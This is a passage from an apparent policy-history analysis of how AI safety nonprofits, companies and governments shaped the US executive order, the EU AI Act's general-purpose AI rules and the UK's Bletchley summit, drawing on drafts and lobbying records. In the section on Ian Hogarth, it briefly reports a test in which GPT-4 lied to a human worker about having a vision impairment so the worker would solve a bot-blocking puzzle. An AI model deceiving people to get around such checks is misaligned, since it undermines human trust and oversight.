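| Civil rights | 3 | Orders on policing (2022) and racial equity (2023) |
| Consumers, patients, passengers and students | 3 | Education Department's report on AI in teaching |
| Privacy, federal use of AI, foreign policy and implementation | 9 | Blueprint; NIST's risk framework |

About 60 percent of the order, everything after section 4, deals with subjects on which the groups worried about catastrophe had little to say. Some of it clearly reflects the Blueprint, whose principles included telling people when an automated system is making decisions about them and letting them reach a human who can reconsider. The order directed the health department to plan for notice to recipients and appeals to human reviewers when automated systems are used in public benefits. The section on federal agencies' own use of AI cites the Blueprint as a source for the safeguards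 it requires.

The labour section has a similar history. It directed the Labor Department to consult unions about job losses, working conditions and the data employers collect on their staff, and to make clear that employers who use AI to monitor workers must still pay them for all the hours they work. Unions wanted such protections and, as allies of the president, were well placed to get them.

The immigration section is harder to attribute. The order told officials to speed up visas for AI experts and make it easier for them to stay, which technology companies and universities had wanted for years. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it, also recommended attracting foreign talent, and Matheny was one of its commissioners. Some of the same people therefore pressed for this section too, but as a way of competing with China.

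Much of section 4 concerns banks, power grids, government data and labels for AI-made content. The passages that safety nonprofits, or RAND, can seriously claim to have influenced are the reporting duties and thresholds, the definition of a dual-use foundation model, and the screening of synthetic DNA. Together they take up about two and a half pages, or 7 percent of the order.

Page counts understate how much those passages mattered. The order applied mainly to the government itself, according to the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Section 4.2 was the main exception. For a company training a frontier model, the paragraph containing the 10²⁶ threshold mattered more than the thirty-odd pages of instructions to federal agencies.

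## Drafts and lobbying records of the EU's foundation-model rules

Successive drafts of the AI Act are public, unlike the White House's drafts of the executive order. Many of the papers that companies and campaigners sent to EU officials are public too. General-purpose AI first appeared in the draft in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The European Commission proposes EU laws. Parliament and the Council each decide what changes they want, and negotiators from the three institutions then settle on one text in private meetings called trilogues. The country that holds the Council's rotating six-month presidency drafts the Council's compromises.

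| Date | Text | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | None |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's Article 52a | Act applies only if the AI has a purpose the act regulates, or becomes part of a system it regulates |
| May–June 2022 | French presidency's text | Providers must meet some of the requirements for high-risk AI, unless they rule out all high-risk uses |
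| December 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk requirements apply, in a form the Commission would settle about 18 months after the act took effect |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Makers of foundation models must find and reduce risks, meet data standards and supply extensive documentation |
| December 2023 | Political deal | Documentation and copyright duties for most models; more duties for those with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |

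The table relies largely on *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University that follows the rules from draft to draft. The thesis contains some errors, such as dating ChatGPT to early 2022 and treating the compute threshold as a speed rather than a total, but it is a detailed attempt to explain why the rules changed.

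### A proposal without general-purpose AI

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose". Software for screening job applicants was high-risk and had to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter faced almost none. Boine and Rolnick (2023) point out in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that GPT-3, which OpenAI had released ten months before the proposal, had no intended purpose in this sense. The strict requirements would have applied to it only when someone used it for something like hiring.

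The Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes quoted in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

The Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August, less than four months after the Commission proposed the act. According to *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), the institute had wanted the act to cover general-purpose systems since the first draft. It told *Wired* at the time that leaving them out would let increasingly powerful technologies escape scrutiny.

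Slovenia added Article 52a three months after the institute's paper, so the paper could have prompted it. But the article did almost the opposite of what the institute wanted. It confirmed that developers of general-purpose AI were outside the act unless their systems had a regulated use. It helped the institute mainly by giving governments a draft clause to argue about, and many sent in comments.

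The Council had already been drafting rules on general-purpose AI for a year when ChatGPT was released. Boine and Rolnick are therefore wrong to say that policymakers decided to add provisions on general-purpose AI after ChatGPT revealed the gap, though their account is right about Parliament's article on foundation models.

### Did France back the Future of Life Institute?

In May 2022, France, which then held the presidency, proposed extending the act to general-purpose AI. Jones reported this in the institute's newsletter as "France backs major FLI position". The French text required developers to show that their systems were accurate, robust and secure against cyberattack, and to maintain a risk management system.

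The institute published its own draft articles the same month. In the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), it asked that providers:

- meet the act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible
- assess foreseeable misuse and keep checking for new risks
- give users safety information, and register their systems in an EU database
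- have a notified body, an outside organisation that certifies products, take part in assessing each system before sale

France's proposal matches the first request fairly well but omits the last, which would have burdened developers the most. Schyns describes the French version as based on "internal control", meaning that companies would assess themselves.

Jones was therefore right that France had adopted a position the institute held. It is much less clear that France did so because of the institute. According to the May paper, France was already reviewing the member states' comments and considering moving the article, so that paper can't have started the process. The institute's 2021 paper was early enough to have started it, but so were the member states' objections to Article 52a.

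Others had asked for the change. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, had argued that leaving general-purpose AI out of the act would push the cost of compliance onto European companies that used such systems. The institute repeated this argument and credited ALLAI. It also noted that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, had suggested a version of its recommendation in his first draft opinion on the act.

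Just before the French announcement, the institute held a workshop for parliamentary assistants with Lilian Edwards, a law professor working with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The workshop might have influenced Parliament, but its assistants don't draft the Council's text. The newsletter mentions no meeting with French officials, though the institute would have had good reason to tell its supporters about one. This is weak evidence that no meeting took place, since officials may prefer to keep such meetings private.

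The institute's 2022 arguments would also have been hard to tell apart from those of groups unconcerned with catastrophic risk. It cited bias against Muslims, leaks of personal data and the burden on small companies, but didn't mention extinction. In the newsletter, Jones gave another reason, to build a culture of safety as the systems became more powerful. If the shared arguments persuaded French officials, those officials could have heard them from several sources, and the institute's share of the credit would be small.

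### How the Council put the rules off

According to the minutes of a meeting on 17 May 2022, some member states welcomed the French proposal and others insisted that the act shouldn't cover general-purpose AI at all.

Google had started objecting before the proposal came out. In April, one of its vice presidents argued at a conference the company sponsored that general-purpose models shouldn't have to follow the high-risk rules. Two of Parliament's negotiators on the act attended the conference. In June, according to Wang, Google told the Commission it could accept duties to keep technical documentation and inform the companies that used its models. But it complained that France's text "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers", and in July it called some of the requirements "difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

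More opposition followed in the autumn, when the Czech Republic held the presidency:

- BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft helped to create, urged the EU to reject the proposals. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, advised its members not to sign BSA's letter, because the exemption would leave them with the work of complying.
- The US government told the Czech presidency that the duties would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible" for all providers to meet.
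- Microsoft signed an open letter that saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI.

*TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also lobbied the EU, sending officials a white paper in September 2022 that argued GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Wang found a white paper with the same title in the Commission's files and dated it to May 2023. On either date, OpenAI was resisting the EU's strictest category for its models within months of Altman asking American senators for a licensing agency.

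By the end of September, the Czech presidency had a compromise that kept general-purpose AI in the act but left the Commission to decide later how the requirements applied. Microsoft's letter was dated November, so it can't have been the source of this idea, although it could have discouraged governments from restoring the French version. Google's complaints came early enough to have influenced the compromise.

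The text that ministers adopted on 6 December was dated 25 November, five days before ChatGPT's release. By then the companies had won a delay but not the exclusion several of them wanted. Schyns called this kicking the can down the road and a win for Big Tech.

### What the meeting counts measure

Schyns also found that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI with 551 lobbyists by mid-January 2023. Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. European Digital Rights, which campaigns for rights online, had 11, and AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decisions, had nine. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 percent of the total. No AI safety nonprofit was in the top ten.

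These counts probably understate the contacts of both small and large groups. Only MEPs with a formal role in negotiating a law had to record meetings, and some did so only after Schyns asked. Assistants didn't have to record theirs, though one told Schyns that "it is the assistants and the political advisors that do the drafting". The Future of Life Institute aimed its workshop at these people, so its most useful contacts may not appear in the data.

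The Council's lobbying records are less complete, since its diplomats don't have to declare meetings with lobbyists. Google had the most meetings in Parliament's data, but we can infer little from that about its influence on the Council's delay, the decision that helped Google most in 2022.

MEPs recorded 287 meetings about the act in 2023, according to Wang, who cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory and Parliament. Two thirds were with companies and trade associations, including seven with OpenAI. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings. Parliament's position became stricter over the next three months, so frequent meetings didn't get the companies what they wanted, at least on the points they cared about most.

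### Parliament's article on foundation models

Parliament had also been debating general-purpose AI as early as the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). In their amendments, the Greens and the Left wanted AI with indeterminate uses to count as high-risk. The liberal group Renew would have required initial developers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the part of the institute's list that France had also taken up. The conservative ECR group wanted to exclude general-purpose systems unless someone gave them a regulated use. In December 2022 the lead MEPs set the issue aside to handle separately.

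ChatGPT revived the debate over regulating general-purpose AI. By 14 March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators had proposed duties for such systems and suggested treating chatbots that wrote text without human supervision as high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter is dated eight days later, so it didn't prompt these proposals, but it may have made strict rules easier for MEPs to defend that spring.

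In April, Parliament moved to a separate set of duties for foundation models, a term introduced by Stanford researchers. Kai Zenner, who ran Voss's office, described the aim as covering the whole "value chain" (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). If developers tested their models early, they could catch problems such as language bias before other companies built products on them. This explanation is based on how the industry works and would make sense to someone who had never worried about AI escaping human control.

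The strongest outside case for this approach came from the present-harms side. In April 2023, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a brief with authors from the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Mozilla Foundation and more than 50 signatories. They argued that:

- general-purpose models carried risks that could not be dealt with only when someone applied them
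- the companies that developed the models had to answer for their data and design choices
- a standard legal disclaimer shouldn't let a developer pass responsibility to its customers

Parliament's June text matched their position on all three. It deleted the exemption for providers who ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, the kind of disclaimer the brief had warned about. Timnit Gebru, one of the authors, had lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, and she and her co-authors did not need the safety nonprofits' arguments. Because groups like these were asking for the same thing, Parliament would probably have regulated developers even if the Future of Life Institute had never campaigned in Brussels.

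The companies opposed the text until the end. On 24 May, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act. He withdrew the remark two days later, after Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, had said the rules were not negotiable. Parliament didn't class foundation models as high-risk, the classification OpenAI had argued against most directly, so Wang's conclusion that it made no effective concession to the large companies is a little too strong.

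### What the institute asked for and what it got

In July 2023, the institute updated its requests for the trilogues. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) supported Parliament's duties for foundation models but asked to extend them to all general-purpose AI. It also asked for "know-your-customer" checks, in which developers find out what their business customers plan to do with a model and cut them off if necessary. The reasons given now included biological weapons, systems that could plan and act, and alignment failures, alongside bias and disinformation.

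The table compares the institute's main requests with the four later texts.

| Request and year | French text, 2022 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI (2021) | Yes | Yes, with details later | Yes | Yes |
| Require accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (2022) | Yes | Put off | Yes, for foundation models | Partly, mainly for models with systemic risk |
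| Involve a notified body before sale (2022, 2023) | No | No | Outside experts only | No |
| Require checks on customers (2023) | No | No | No | No |
| End the exemption for ruling out high-risk uses (2023) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Put the rules in the act itself (2023) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treat all general-purpose AI as one category (2023) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but with a stricter tier |
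| Create an EU agency for AI (2023) | No | No | Yes | An office inside the Commission |

The institute did well on preference attainment, getting all or part of six of its eight requests in the final deal, including its first. But Parliament had adopted three of the 2023 requests a month before Brakel and Uuk published them. For those three, the institute was asking negotiators to keep what Parliament had put in, so the match can't show that the provisions came from the institute.

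The institute had the least success with its most distinctive requests. No text required a notified body to assess general-purpose AI before sale. No text required customer checks either, even though Brakel and Uuk pointed out that Microsoft had proposed a version of them and that OpenAI favoured such measures. The institute had also opposed splitting foundation models off from the single category, but so had the Council, which, unlike the institute, had a vote.

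The strongest argument for the institute's influence is that it helped keep the subject under discussion before most politicians cared about it. When ChatGPT made regulation more politically feasible, MEPs already had definitions, objections and draft articles to work with. If that shortened the debate, the institute deserves part of the credit for the rules being ready by December 2023. This is plausible, but it depends on how much the institute contributed to the earlier debate, which also involved Slovenia, France, ALLAI and several party groups.

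### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the November revolt

After June 2023, the main threat to the rules came from two European startups and their governments. Mistral, a French company founded that April, met the Commission's digital department in July and held three meetings with MEPs in October. Cédric O, its public affairs chief and a shareholder, had supported tighter AI regulation as France's digital minister, but he now warned that the act could kill the company.

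O also helped start an open letter in which executives of some 150 European companies said the act would endanger Europe's competitiveness, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. The others who started it were the chair of Airbus and a partner in a venture capital fund.

The German company Aleph Alpha had even better access. It met with members of the federal government 12 times between June and November, including once with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, and its founder attended a cabinet meeting in August. Both companies wanted the EU to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models mostly unregulated.

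French, German and Italian ministers met technology companies in October. Afterwards Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". On 9 November the three governments told the other member states that they opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Ten days later they set out this position in a joint paper, which proposed codes of conduct and "model cards" (short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails).

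Wang tests three explanations for why the two startups succeeded where Google and Microsoft had failed. The first is that the startups had privileged access to their governments, which Wang thinks the evidence supports. The second is that they made different arguments, which Wang rejects because both groups said that regulation would damage European competitiveness. The third is that officials trusted the startups more. Wang accepts this too, but admits that the evidence is indirect. Officials saw the startups as the basis for European independence in AI, and didn't get especially good technical information from them.

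The explanation fits what Baumgartner and colleagues found in Washington, where government support mattered far more than money. It also fits a 2024 study by Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith of responses to the EU's public consultations on AI. They found that businesses wanted looser rules than other groups did, and that the gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. Those responses concerned AI in general, so they are only background to the November dispute.

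Wang's account may underestimate the influence of the large American companies. On 13 October, Microsoft suggested that the EU use a compute threshold to separate ordinary foundation models from "advanced" ones, and the deal did this. Wang found few records of American companies lobbying national governments directly, but governments don't have to publish such records, so the shortage is weak evidence that little lobbying took place.

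Mistral and Aleph Alpha lost on their main demand. The AI Act deal put binding duties on model makers, and both startups had opposed such duties, as had the governments of France, Germany and Italy. The governments did get some relief for open-source models, lighter duties for most others, and documentation resembling the model cards they had proposed. The final rules were still stricter than the Council's position a year earlier, which had left the details to the Commission, so whether the EU softened its rules depends on which draft they are compared with.

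The last weakness matters most for judging the nonprofits' influence. Wang's thesis lists EU institutions, national governments and companies as actors, but no campaign groups, so it couldn't have found that the nonprofits helped to save the binding rules in November. Parliament had its own reasons to hold out, since it had voted for stricter duties in June. All sides were also under pressure to reach a deal before Spain's presidency ended in December and Parliament faced elections the following June.

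### Where the two tiers and the threshold came from

The idea of stricter duties for the most powerful models had several possible sources. Parliament had separated foundation models from other general-purpose AI in April. Four days after Microsoft's proposal, Spain, which held the presidency, introduced a category for very capable foundation models. Google opposed it, arguing that nobody yet had a clear basis for dividing models into tiers. Four days is very little time to draft and clear a compromise, so Microsoft may have been responding to an idea already in circulation.

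On 20 November, after the joint paper from France, Germany and Italy, EU negotiators discussed a Commission compromise that set the threshold for "high-impact" models at 10²⁶ operations. The Commission most likely took the figure from President Biden's order, which had used it three weeks earlier. If so, the safety nonprofits influenced the EU's initial threshold only as far as they had influenced the American one.

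By the final trilogue in December, negotiators had lowered the threshold to 10²⁵. This made the rules stricter because a lower threshold covers more models, though Wang treats it as one more step in the retreat. The new threshold also covered GPT-4, which Wang names as the only model above it at the time. ChatGPT had made the legislation urgent, so Parliament would have found it hard to defend the law if its strictest duties had not applied to the model behind ChatGPT.

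A model above the threshold is presumed to carry systemic risk, but its company can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. These rules gave officials more discretion than the American threshold did and suggest that the drafters regarded computing power as a rough guide to danger.

The safety nonprofits' concerns appear most clearly in Recital 110 of the final act, which explains systemic risk. It mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as well as models that make copies of themselves. Neither idea appears in the institute's 2022 paper. The first is almost word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, and the second was among the dangers that American companies had promised in July to test for. The recital attributes the list to "international approaches", so the EU's negotiators apparently borrowed language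 that other governments had already accepted.

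## Timing, appointments and advisers' accounts of the Bletchley summit

EU negotiators repeated a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, "alignment with human intent", in the AI Act. Britain hosted the summit that produced the declaration, yet seven months earlier its government's plans had barely mentioned catastrophic AI risk. Journalists and officials have since credited the change to a newspaper article, an open letter, the heads of the AI labs and a network of effective altruists. The timing rules out some of these as causes of particular steps.

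| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 March | The government publishes a white paper on regulating AI |
| Mid-April | The Financial Times runs Ian Hogarth's article on "God-like AI" |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 18 June | The government names Hogarth chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce |
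| July or August | The Centre for Long-Term Resilience presents a paper on frontier models at No 10 |
| September | The taskforce takes the name Frontier AI Taskforce and announces partners; Anthropic publishes its scaling policy |
| 26–27 October | Sunak speaks about extinction; AI companies publish safety policies |
| 1 November | Countries at the summit issue the declaration |

### The March white paper

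In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), ministers promised not to legislate at first and left AI to existing regulators. They thought it "premature" to take specific action on foundation models. The paper mentions existential risk only in part of one sentence, in a box on risk assessment, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a new central team would monitor.

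The government's white paper showed some interest in the safety groups' ideas. It raised the possibility of monitoring large language models by the computing power used to train them, perhaps with a legal duty to report models over a certain size. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) welcomed this and pointed out that the government had cited a paper on monitoring AI development by Jess Whittlestone, a former CSER researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The citation shows that officials knew of the paper, but a nonprofit and a lab could both claim credit for it.

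In the National AI Strategy of September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT, the government had already said that it took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence that wasn't aligned with human aims. GovAI and Demos (2024), in a briefing for a roundtable on British AI policy, listed that strategy among the steps that led to the summit. The safety groups may have helped get that statement into the strategy, but it had little visible effect on policy for the next eighteen months.

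The official estimate of the danger also changed little in 2023. In a paper for the summit, the Government Office for Science wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. It still thought this "highly unlikely", according to City A.M.'s *No10*, which is close to the "low probability" of March. The UK government also argued in its research for the summit that a model could be dangerous without being an artificial general intelligence. Officials, or their ministers, decided to hold a summit about a catastrophe that officials still seem to have thought unlikely.

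### The Downing Street meeting

The clearest early sign of the shift is a joint statement from 24 May, eight weeks after the white paper. Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that day. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as well as voluntary steps the labs were considering.

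The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement six days later, so its publication can't explain why existential threats were on the agenda. The pause letter, Hogarth's article and the labs' own warnings all came early enough to explain it. Altman, for example, had said earlier that year that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us".

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a different account, based on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting. They said Sunak surprised his guests by asking why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. That describes the extinction statement, which wasn't public yet. The sources can't have meant the pause letter, because none of the three men had signed it.

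Sunak may have seen the statement in advance, because it must have been circulating among signatories by then. If so, a nonprofit's document helped set the agenda of a prime minister's meeting, which would be among the best evidence of nonprofit influence in 2023. It seems more likely that the sources merged the meeting with a later conversation, since that is an easy mistake to make after twenty months.

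The same doubt applies to TIME's report that Sunak invited the three men to the summit at this meeting. If he did, he had decided to hold it before the extinction statement was published. The public record shows only that he announced it eight days after the statement, around his first trip to the White House as prime minister. Eight days is a short time to plan an international summit and raise it with the Americans, but the government could have announced it first and planned it afterwards.

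Sunak also asked the labs to let British officials test new models before release. On 12 June he told a technology conference that they had promised "early or priority access", although nobody had worked out what this meant. Officials then asked for the models' weights. The labs refused, and the government dropped the request once it realised it could run its tests through a chat interface. TIME calls this an early lesson in who held the real power. The government needed the labs' goodwill to test anything, which also suggests a limit on what any nonprofit could have won through Downing Street that summer.

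### What officials remember

For *The silent coup* (2026), published in the New Statesman, Will Dunn interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers, technologists and MPs. The warnings they remembered came mostly from the AI labs. According to Dunn, Henry de Zoete told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned White House officials that the labs did not fully understand how their models worked or how dangerous they could be. De Zoete, who had once worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing.

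De Zoete became Sunak's adviser on AI and, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Henry de Zoete*, led the British approach to AI, including the summit and the creation of the AI Safety Institute. His account of who alarmed the government therefore matters more than most. Dunn's other stories also involve famous visitors. Altman played Sunak a convincing deepfake of his own voice, much like the demonstration that impressed President Biden. Geoffrey Hinton told a Cabinet Office minister, Alex Burghart, to worry about a superintelligent system that could talk people into things. Hassabis briefed Sunak on whether AI posed an existential threat.

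Dunn dates de Zoete's arrival to 2022 and Altman's demonstration to early 2023. If those dates are right, the labs' warning may have reached Downing Street before the white paper, which shows little trace of it. Perhaps the department writing the white paper hadn't heard the warning, or perhaps people remember the events as a few months earlier than they were. Officials may also remember meeting a Nobel laureate better than reading a think tank's memo, so their recollections probably understate the nonprofits' role.

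Hassabis's message also seems to have varied with the government in power. In November 2024, the science minister brought him to Keir Starmer's cabinet, where he presented AI as a solution to the state's problems rather than a threat. Ministers struggling with budget cuts were enthusiastic. A lab head with access can be influential, but in both cases the politicians already had a use for his message.

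Not all the companies wanted a summit about danger. One former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the government was "putting people off AI". Any credit for the summit's focus on safety therefore belongs to a few labs, not the industry as a whole.

### Ian Hogarth and the taskforce

Hogarth is a technology investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. In his April article he urged governments to slow the race between a few companies to build what he called God-like AI, which he said could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He also wanted legislators to question lab leaders under oath, and an international body for research on the most advanced systems, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

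Hogarth says he became afraid that February, before GPT-4 and the pause letter, when a researcher at a London dinner party of AI experts told him that artificial general intelligence was possible "from now onwards". His article also describes a test in which GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Hogarth credits the test to OpenAI, but it was run by a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

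The government made Ian Hogarth chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce on 18 June. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* explained that the taskforce had £100 million to start with and that officials had modelled it on the team that bought Covid vaccines. Tech Monitor reported that Hogarth would sell his AI interests. He was an investor with shares in a lab, so he doesn't count as a safety nonprofit, even if he agreed with one.

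The ministers who planned the taskforce in March wanted it to build British capability in foundation models. Politico later reported that Hogarth's arrival brought a new emphasis on safety. He may well have increased that emphasis, but the joint statement of 24 May, 25 days before his appointment, already described the taskforce as advancing "approaches to AI safety". It seems at least as likely that the government chose Hogarth because it had become interested in safety, and that his article had made him the obvious candidate.

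His appointment mattered more for the recruitment that followed. In June he cited the extinction statement when he appealed for AI specialists to join the taskforce. Recruiters looked for people who could test whether a model was dangerous, and in 2023 many such people worked at nonprofits or labs that shared his concerns.

### Politico's investigation

The fullest case for nonprofit influence in Britain is Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, which Politico published on 14 September 2023. Clarke argued that advisers sympathetic to effective altruism, together with Sunak's closeness to the labs, had pushed existential risk up the agenda.

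Her best evidence concerns the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that former civil servants set up in 2020 and that gets most of its money from a fund created by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to a CLTR memo that Clarke saw, CLTR had presented "Frontier AI Regulation", the July paper that anticipated the wording of Biden's order, at No 10 to the prime minister's special advisers on AI and senior officials from the technology department. The memo also said that Whittlestone, by then CLTR's head of AI policy, would soon work in the department one day a week until the summit.

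The memo was written for supporters and might exaggerate, but it names a specific meeting and the kinds of officials who came, which someone could have denied. The government disputed the movement's influence on its policy but, as far as Clarke's article shows, did not dispute the meeting, so it is safe to accept that CLTR had real access.

CLTR presented the paper at least three weeks after Sunak announced the summit, and the secondment came later still, so neither can have caused the summit. Both came early enough to affect its subject, since the government announced in September that the summit would focus on "frontier AI" and added "frontier" to the taskforce's name. The paper is a plausible source for the word, but so is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched on 26 July.

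In its response to the white paper, CLTR asked for standards for everyone who built or used foundation models, groundwork for regulating frontier models, and a voluntary pilot in which labs would share information about their models' capabilities and their use of computing power. In August, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), a group that included Whittlestone, wrote in a briefing paper for the government that Britain was "inadequately resilient" to AI risks and should act at once. Britain didn't pass a law on frontier models. The labs voluntarily shared some of the information CLTR wanted, though Sunak had struck his access deal before the summer's briefings.

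Clarke also reported that effective-altruist donors had funded three of the taskforce's four new partners: the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project and ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's testing arm. The government was going to need outside help to look for dangerous capabilities, and ARC Evals was one of the few groups that had tested a frontier model for them. ARC Evals may have existed because of its funding, but its experience is enough to explain why the taskforce chose it. The taskforce's advisers also included senior figures from national security.

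Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research agency ARIA and represented Sunak in the summit negotiations, told an effective-altruism conference in London in June that most people in policy were "not familiar" with arguments about risk that most of his audience knew well. He encouraged people who cared about AI safety to join the government or go on secondment, but cautioned that apocalyptic talk rarely worked on policymakers.

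Clifford's speech shows that a senior adviser wanted the safety community inside government. It also suggests that not many of its members were there by June, since he was still trying to recruit them. A government spokesperson told Politico that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement".

The best counterargument in the article comes from Haydn Belfield, a CSER researcher who identifies as an effective altruist. He said that groups like his had been petitioning the government for years. "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it," he told Clarke. "I just think the world's gotten worse." Belfield had some reason to be modest, because the article was about his movement's supposedly excessive power, but people who depend on donors rarely volunteer that their lobbying hasn't improved.

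If the lobbying was constant but the response changed in 2023, something else must have made ministers receptive. The earlier lobbying could still have mattered, because papers, experts and a vocabulary were already available when ministers suddenly wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI.

### From ARC Evals to the companies' safety policies

One proposal can be traced from a nonprofit to a lab and then to the British government. ARC Evals developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits to what it will do if its models become dangerous. The company lists worrying capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests for them as it trains larger models. If a model reaches one of these capabilities, the company must have stronger protections ready before it continues.

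Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It borrowed the policy's numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its help and said that ARC Evals' framework had inspired the company's approach. Anthropic had an incentive to share credit, because association with an independent tester makes a lab more credible. But the acknowledgement is specific and was made at the time, so it is strong evidence of a link between the nonprofit and the lab.

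The British government then asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and seven did. To help them, it issued a guide to good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, in late October. The first practice in the guide was "responsible capability scaling", an idea that came from ARC Evals, which called it "responsible scaling".

ARC Evals' idea could have reached officials through Anthropic's example or directly, since ARC Evals was a partner of the taskforce. Having two routes makes its influence more likely, because the idea could have arrived even if one had failed. Anthropic therefore deserves less credit than one would infer from the dates alone.

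Without ARC Evals, the government might still have asked companies to explain how they kept their models safe. The companies had promised the White House in July to report on what their models could do, and a prime minister hosting a summit would want something to announce. But the government probably wouldn't have asked for policies built around levels of dangerous capability, at least not by October. ARC Evals contributed to the content of the request, but the effect in the autumn of 2023 was modest. Most of the other companies mainly described what they were already doing, and nobody could penalise them for changing their minds.

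### The declaration's wording

The British government pushed hard for the declaration's most alarming phrase. Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported that Sunak wanted other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The final text included the word "catastrophic", referring to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

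The declaration's drafts aren't public, so nobody outside the negotiations can say which government wrote each line. But some phrases clearly resemble earlier wording. The table shows passages from the declaration beside the nearest earlier text or request.

| Passage in the declaration | Nearest earlier text or request |
|---|---|
| "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Sunak's request in October |
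| "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Research on AI alignment, by nonprofits, academics and labs |
| A "particularly strong responsibility" on frontier developers, including safety testing | The July commitments; CLTR's proposals |
| Openness about "plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities" | The companies' safety policies, and through them ARC Evals |
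| A "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation | The title of Britain's March white paper |
| Classes of risk "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" | The AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk |
| Human rights, fairness, bias mitigation and privacy | Earlier international principles on AI ethics |
| The UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the "digital divide" | Developing countries' demands at the UN |

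Safety groups had the most reason to want the passages near the top of the table. "Alignment" is the strongest match, because diplomats did not traditionally use the word in this sense. But an official could have taken it from CLTR, DeepMind or the March white paper, which mentioned that developers were exploring "alignment theory".

In return, the other governments got a document that isn't mainly about catastrophe. It begins with AI's benefits, lists uses in housing, employment, education and justice, and describes issues such as fairness and privacy as "critically important". In several passages the signatories promise to work through "existing international fora", which would reassure any government that didn't want Britain to create a rival to the UN or the G7.

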